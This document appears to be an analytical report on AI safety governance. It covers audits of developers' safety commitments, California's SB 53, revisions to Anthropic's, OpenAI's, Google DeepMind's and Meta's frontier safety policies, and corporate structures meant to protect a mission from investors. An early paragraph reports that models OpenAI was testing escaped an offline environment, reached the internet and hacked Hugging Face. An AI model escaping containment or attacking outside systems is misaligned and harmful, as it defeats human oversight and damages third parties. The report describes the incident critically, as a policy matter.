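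Google also said that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model, but only after the March release. Under the Seoul text, companies need only consider outside evaluations, including by governments, "as appropriate", so they have wide discretion here too. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do more by the end of 2024, when both had signed agreements giving the American government's testing institute direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues gave the two companies their points for sharing information with government because of these agreements. The American and British institutes tested one new model from each company before its release that autumn. Such agreements make early testing possible, but an auditor would need to check every later release to know whether it had become routine.

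### California's SB 53 and the limits of disclosure

SB 53 gives California a way to check some of what AI developers claim. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Verification was still at an early stage in November 2026, when the report advised California on basic matters such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Verification also requires people with rare expertise, whom the companies also want to hire. One of the report's authors has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

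The best-known safety failure of 2026 occurred in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the attack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before he signed SB 53, and state senator Scott Wiener regards the outcome as a mistake.

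California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The state's attorney general alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and says it is strengthening its controls and isolating its tests better. The newspaper describes a case about public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, not about SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. Even if the state wins, the case might therefore not settle whether OpenAI did so.

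The attack also provides some evidence of how well the audits measure safety. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study and the highest grade for risk assessment in the 2026 index. Both used evidence from before July 2026, so neither could have taken the attack into account. However, none of the 30 questions about the White House commitments covers how securely a company isolates a model during testing, so OpenAI could have had the accident even with a perfect score. The index's reviewers addressed a related risk when they advised OpenAI to evaluate the dangers of using models internally before it did so widely, rather than afterwards. One accident can't show that high scorers are no safer than low scorers, and a company that publishes little may have accidents that nobody hears about.

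Auditors with access to the companies could examine their conduct directly. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to have an outside party assess their safety practices. The assessors will report to a committee of each company's board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Unless the companies publish those reports, the public will have to trust the results, as people living near American reactors have to trust the nuclear industry's private grades. Wang and colleagues had proposed a cheaper, public alternative. Six months after making a pledge, each company would publish what it had done to keep it, including anything it would not have done otherwise.

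## How the texts of AI safety policies have changed

An audit checks a company's conduct against its current promises. But AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, so a developer could pass every audit by deleting each rule shortly before breaking it. Comparing successive versions of a framework shows which promises a developer dropped, when, and what reason it gave. This is a poor guide to how a company behaves, since it can change its wording without changing its behaviour, or vice versa.

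### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The RSP has the longest record, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, Anthropic tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and made the pause commitment. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

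The pause commitment had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up its models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The exception would not have covered a respectable competitor with weaker filters.

In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. In that case, it promised to press the US government for regulation. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, so ordinary competition could trigger the exception.

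The wider exception was arguably the most important change in version 2.0, but Anthropic put it in a footnote, and readers could easily miss it. The opening paragraph of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic kept that opening in both 2025 versions. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the policy's whole history. Its entry for October 2024 says that Anthropic was maintaining its commitment, then lists eleven notable changes, which do not include the wider exception.

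Several of the eleven changes loosened the rules on testing. Anthropic raised the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold. Finally, it dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold.

Some of these changes followed small breaches. In a review on its policy page, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

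- it finished one round of tests three days late
- it replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy
- it left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability
- it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It then relaxed the rules on timing and on the buffer, arguing that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet confidently predict a precise buffer. Both reasons would apply even to a company with no competitors, so the changes seem to reflect lessons from experience more than a retreat from its commitments. Outsiders would also have struggled to discover a three-day delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

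The changes of 2025 are harder to judge because of their timing. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated its ASL-3 protections. By then, the promise would have required tests for ASL-4. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. This is a fair criticism of the old design, but reconsidering a list is much easier than writing the tests.

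On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to claim it had met. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require protection against were the most skilled employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of novices getting round its filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model would hardly affect this danger. This argument is about risk rather than cost, and it may be right. The timing fits the prediction that companies weaken promises as a test approaches, but it would also fit if engineers discover the faults in a standard only when they try to meet it.

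### What Anthropic removed, kept and added in version 3.0

The pause commitment was the most prominent of the promises that Anthropic dropped on 24 February 2026. It now specifies safeguards for one level of capability ahead instead of two. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber attacks. According to Williams and Freund, it gave no explanation for narrowing the list.

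Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI that helps to build AI. Previously, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and no longer promised an affirmative case.

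Of all the changes to the RSP, this is the clearest example of Anthropic changing a threshold that its models were approaching. In Anthropic's defence, besides making its own judgement that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covers part of what the old rule would have required.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and strengthened its promise about them in one respect. Under version 2, it could have lowered them if a rival had weaker ones, but it now promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

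The main additions were Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If its case depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe its rivals' safeguards and its own efforts to obtain regulation. These requirements keep part of the old exception as a reporting procedure.

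One goal on the Roadmap was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for finding ways round Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to match all the outsiders whom the company pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026. A non-binding goal can evidently motivate work, though Anthropic both set this one and judged whether it had succeeded.

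Version 3 also contains promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match those competitors' overall protection, delaying if necessary |
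| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's new policy retains some promises to pause. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are strict or far behind.

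The starting point matters most when the facts are unclear. Suppose a competitor is about to release a powerful model and Anthropic can't find out how well the competitor has protected it. Under version 2, Anthropic would have had no clear ground for using the exception, so it would still have had to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready. Under version 3, it may carry on because it has no strong evidence either way. Anthropic writes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

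### Later versions, and a threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, which addressed a worry among readers but did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, of 8 July, loosened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance, but now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal cuts. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

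Anthropic has had the most trouble with the new threshold for AI research. It rewrote the definition in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and acknowledges that the idea has been hard to specify. Under the current definition, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard because progress multiplies. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

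In version 3.4, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a constant pace is weak evidence of that. The reason is coherent, but a company could hand over most of its research to AI without reaching the threshold.

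On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 2 November, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based its later decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

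The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Probably nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so the decision had to depend on judgement. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models.

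It is also unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The promise to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross it. So Anthropic can say that it has met the threshold while having no model that counts as highly capable. Once it has such a model or is about to, it must delay if it can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must also delay if its protections are weaker than those of competitors with such a model and it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can make that case. Both kinds of evidence would be hard to obtain in a close race.

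Meeting the threshold does commit Anthropic to several safety projects. It must keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It must also do ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour with methods that examine their internal workings. Some of this overlaps with goals already on the Roadmap. Another revision may follow, since IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that the prospectus discussed possible policy changes "to keep humans in control of frontier model development".

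### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for giving up the pause commitment was that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Its announcement contains no estimate of how much of its lead the company would lose by pausing or how much more dangerous its rivals are, although the break-even condition for a pause depends on both. Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation of a situation in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, and it accepts in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

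Anthropic also had more specific reasons. It had hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but found that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that nobody could yet achieve the highest of its five security levels and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

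The second main argument is that rigid thresholds discourage companies from admitting that they have crossed them. This problem arises when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

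Anthropic's conduct offers some support for the argument. In February 2026, when crossing the research threshold would have triggered a demanding duty, it decided that its model had not crossed it, but admitted that it was hard to be sure. In November, when less was at stake, it declared a threshold met on the basis of forecasts. But the models had improved in those nine months and the two thresholds were different. By November, Anthropic was also selling shares, and investors could have sued it for hiding an important risk. On the other hand, the company activated ASL-3 under the old policy without proof that the threshold had been crossed, so demanding rules don't always lead a company to deny that it has reached a threshold. However, a long pause might have been harder for Anthropic to sustain than those safeguards were.

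Critics such as Habryka object less to the new policy than to Anthropic having let people believe the old one was binding. The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt the company, and Amodei replied with a list of costly things it had done for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which covers the exchange, accepts that those actions were expensive. The actions are evidence of how much Anthropic cares about safety, but they don't address the complaint that it misled people about one promise.

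Anthropic's pause commitment was never unconditional, but until October 2024 only something like an extreme emergency would have released the company from it without a change to the policy. Anyone who joined or praised the company in that first year was right to think the rules made no allowance for ordinary competition. After that date, the wider exception was in a footnote, and someone who read only the opening paragraph would still have thought there was no such allowance. Anthropic is therefore right that the commitment had become conditional well before version 3.0, but it did little to make this known, as its critics say.

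The texts also don't show an open breach in February 2026, because the pause commitment was still untested. They can't show how many people relied on the promise or whether pausing alone would make the world more dangerous.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, explain why they became more positive about the change. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and lose its position among the leaders. It could keep the commitment and then invoke the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which they consider the best option. They also worried less than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

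If the promise was never credible, Anthropic lost little safety by dropping it, but it had also been getting credit for something it was unlikely to do. Williams and Freund see a real loss in the change, because a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning that the danger was serious, whereas few people will react to a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and carries on. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of the most capable models, neither of which would have required it to give up its lead.

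### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI began with simpler rules about when to stop. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing any model that still had a critical grade.

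OpenAI replaced this in April 2025 with two thresholds, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for what counts as minimising them. Those requirements matter a great deal because the promise now depends on OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards instead of a grade for the remaining risk. This may make little difference in practice, since OpenAI also assigned the grades.

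The same update introduced OpenAI's own exception for competitors, under which it may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) connects this change to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

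Requiring a public announcement is useful because it prevents a developer from loosening its rules quietly. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is weaker than it seems, because almost any safeguard would satisfy it if the rival had none. Once several developers have such exceptions, one careless release could allow them all to loosen their rules at about the same time.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The 2023 version rated a model as critical if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that OpenAI is still responsible for its share of the problem, even if society may have to deal with much of it. A rule against excessive persuasiveness would also be unusually inconvenient for a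 company that sells a product to hundreds of millions of people. That doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the category for commercial reasons, but its stated reason is weak because OpenAI wrote the definition itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to minimising the risks of a Critical-level model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It also commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This resembles Anthropic's old pause commitment, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard and meeting it, and OpenAI decides whether the standard is good enough.

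The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the attack on Hugging Face and its evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. OpenAI was still using its published threshold when complying with it became commercially costly, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic, by comparison, had replaced its research threshold when it became difficult to rule out that a model had reached it.

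### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had made its strictest safeguards conditional on its competitors' actions a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some of them as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. This attracted far less criticism than Anthropic's change, probably partly because Google had never made such a prominent promise to pause, so fewer people felt that it had taken something away. This difference gives companies a reason to promise less, which is a problem for critics who want them to promise more.

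Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework again that September. It defined its capability thresholds more precisely, so that they would cover only the threats that need the strictest treatment, and explained more fully how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Both developers had similar evidence, so the state of the science can't fully explain either decision. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a further set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

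Narrower definitions can strengthen a policy by letting a company concentrate its effort, but they may also weaken it by leaving a dangerous model just outside the rules. Google DeepMind says it continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which reduces this danger, though it doesn't specify in the announcement how strong those early safeguards must be.

In its first framework, of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes if Meta could not reduce the risk. A model can't uniquely enable something that people can already do with a rival's model, so the promise might no longer apply if a competitor released an equally dangerous system first, even with the framework's text unchanged. OpenAI's exception has a similar effect, but OpenAI has to announce when it is using it.

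### The direction of the changes

| Date | Policy | Clause | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Exception for competitors widened beyond extreme emergencies | Weaker | None in the change log |
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three | Weaker | Frequent deadlines led to poorer tests |
| March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
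| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework | Possible adjustment if a rival releases a high-risk system | Weaker | A rival's release may change the overall danger |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework | Persuasion removed | Narrower | Outside the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Few such people, with little effect on the risk |
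| September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Stronger | Models may become powerful manipulators |
| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Pause commitment removed | Weaker | Pausing alone hands the lead to others |
| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do | Stronger | Separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmap | Stronger | Transparency, and pressure on the company to meet its goals |
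| April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Trust can demand outside review | Stronger | None in the change log |
| July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Fewer staff sure to see full Risk Reports | Weaker | Growth of the company and sensitive information |

The changes differ too much in importance for counting them to be useful. But most of the weaker clauses concern what a company must do before it may continue, while several of the stronger ones concern what it must publish or who may review it. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, because a report costs a company much less than a delay. The same pattern would appear if companies had honestly learned that they could describe risks better than they could write rules for them. The companies' stated reasons don't help much in deciding between these explanations, since a company would offer a respectable reason in either case.

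Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matches what California and the European Union now expect developers to provide under new laws. If Anthropic had to give regulators much of this information anyway, the reports make up for less of the loss of the pause commitment than they appear to. But publishing the reports goes further than sending them to regulators, as does explaining why the benefits justify the risks.

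### Voluntary policies beside legal ones

Developers have also begun to write separate documents to address legal requirements. Anthropic covers requirements such as California's in its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

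Companies can have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If a court can fine a company for missing a goal, the company will set only goals it is certain to reach, so a separate voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious ones. But this arrangement may also put the most important promises where regulators can't enforce them. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is the weaker of its two documents and contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. If California's requirement to publish a justification for each change covers only the compliance documents, a developer could weaken its voluntary policy without having to explain why.

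## Corporate structures meant to protect a mission from investors

A developer that writes its own safety policy can also weaken it, unless someone outside its management has the power to block the change. Some companies have given that power to a mission guardian, a person or body with a legal right to put the company's mission above its investors' interests. For example, a nonprofit can control the company, a trust can hold special shares, or a contract can reserve certain decisions for independent directors. Legal documents show who holds these powers, but they are a poor guide to whether the holders will be willing to use them.

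Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only three companies that took money from profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed guardians overrule those investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians whom investors can't remove may harm both the investors and the mission.

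### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics, and Unilever agreed to share control to close the deal. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. An independent board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Nine of the board's eleven members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

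The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. According to the board's account in a later lawsuit against Unilever, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 and dropped the plan after the board objected that it would devastate the local economy. If this account is accurate, the board made an investor give up savings for the sake of the mission, as the agreement intended.

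The open conflict began in July 2021. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made the ice cream under licence since the 1980s and sold it in Israel and in territories Israel has controlled since 1967. The board wanted to end sales in the territories. Zinger could hardly stop selling only there, because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location. Over Unilever's objections, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise, which the board had not wanted, that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel through a different arrangement.

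Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest, and some consumers boycotted the company. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board by giving Zinger what he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The board sued but failed to stop him. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, so the board's decisions can no longer hurt Unilever. New term limits forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, that December.

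The 2000 agreement was weakest where the two sides' powers overlapped. A licence to sell ice cream in a disputed territory is a use of the brand, which the board was supposed to protect, but it is also an ordinary business operation, which Unilever controlled. The scope of the mission was also open to dispute. Fried and Reiter think the board went beyond it, because the founding documents describe a "nonpartisan" mission and list priorities such as sustainable farming and charity. The board considered the decision part of its social mission. Fried is not a complete outsider, since he discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

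### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no investors to satisfy. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors still had a strong interest in profit, but the cap took away their claim on the almost unlimited wealth that OpenAI thought advanced AI might create.

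On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted partly for safety reasons. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares, which the crisis had put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of the directors who had been on the board with him eventually left.

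The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and no investor had the votes to stop them. They lost because a developer is worth little without its staff, and the staff could get jobs elsewhere. The directors also explained very little to employees and the public, which made it harder for anyone who shared their concerns to support them. A better explanation might have kept more of the staff, so the crisis is only partly a test of the legal structure.

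OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise its nonprofit. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares.

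The foundation still has more power than its shareholding suggests. According to Fried and Reiter, it appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions, while its safety and security committee can block the company's actions on those subjects. The company's directors must ignore investors' interests when deciding safety and security questions. However, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are unlikely to object to a risky release they have already approved there.

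OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. The nonprofit's 2023 filing described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 filing omitted "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The new wording closely follows a charter that OpenAI published in 2018, so the change is weaker evidence of a retreat than it first appears. A mission statement is too vague to count as a safety commitment, but its wording can matter if a regulator or court later has to decide what the guardians were supposed to protect.

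Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. When a promise erodes gradually, it is hard to know when to sue. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit was still in control, but a donor who waited for an unmistakable breach might find that the period for suing had begun years earlier. Musk also had a commercial reason to sue because he owned a competing developer, xAI. The attorneys general have no such conflict and won some concessions in 2025, but they have many other charities to supervise.

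### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before its board crisis. They organised their company as a Delaware public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust holds Class T stock, which gives it no share of the profits but lets it elect directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains, and eventually reached a majority.

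Just before Anthropic went public, the trust's majority on the board was less secure than it looked. In early October 2026 the board had seven seats. The trust had the right to fill four, ordinary shareholders two and preferred investors one. But one of the trust's seats was empty, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the board had split along those lines, he would have had the deciding vote on any proposal to restrain him. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

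Critics were more worried that shareholders could abolish the trust. What Anthropic called a failsafe let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details, and so had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter gave the trust some protection because, as loops explains, shareholders could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. The failsafe must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which was not public, so outsiders could not check how many votes it took.

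### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic now

Anthropic rearranged these powers when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N, which normally has no vote, and employees other than the founders receive Class E, which votes only on limited matters. The trust keeps Class T, and elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company set up by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

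Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven can direct it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven together own about 10% of Anthropic, so four of them might own 6% and control a majority of the general vote. They would keep that control even if they sold most of their shares, because their extra votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

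| Decision | Who makes it | Who could prevent or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing four of the seven directors | The trust | Probably the founders and employees together, by overruling the trust |
| Choosing the other three directors | The founders, through the Class F share | No group of public shareholders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust, by replacing its directors before or after the vote |
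| Merging with another company | The board and then the shareholders | The trust through its directors, or the founders through their votes |

The first row matters most for the trust's independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Public shareholders can't do so alone under any rule that requires a majority of the general vote, since they hold at most 49.9% of it. The power to overrule the trust has therefore passed from investors in general to the founders and employees. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ceasing to exist, in which case it would still require directors to follow its public benefit purpose.

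In an ordinary dispute, the trust could act without anyone's permission. If it thought Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, it could replace any of its four directors who disagreed, and the new majority could delay the release or dismiss him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* stresses that the trust cannot do either directly. The founders could then ask employees, who appear to have a legal vote, to help them overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in 2023, but nine in ten of them sided with their chief executive against the board.

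The trust should grow stronger as the founders leave. The Standard reports that once most of them have left, the Class F share lapses and the board divides into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. A hostile shareholder could then replace only about a third of the directors in any year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. They know how to run large companies, but they will need expert advice to judge whether a model is dangerous.

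### What investors were told, and what the listing changed

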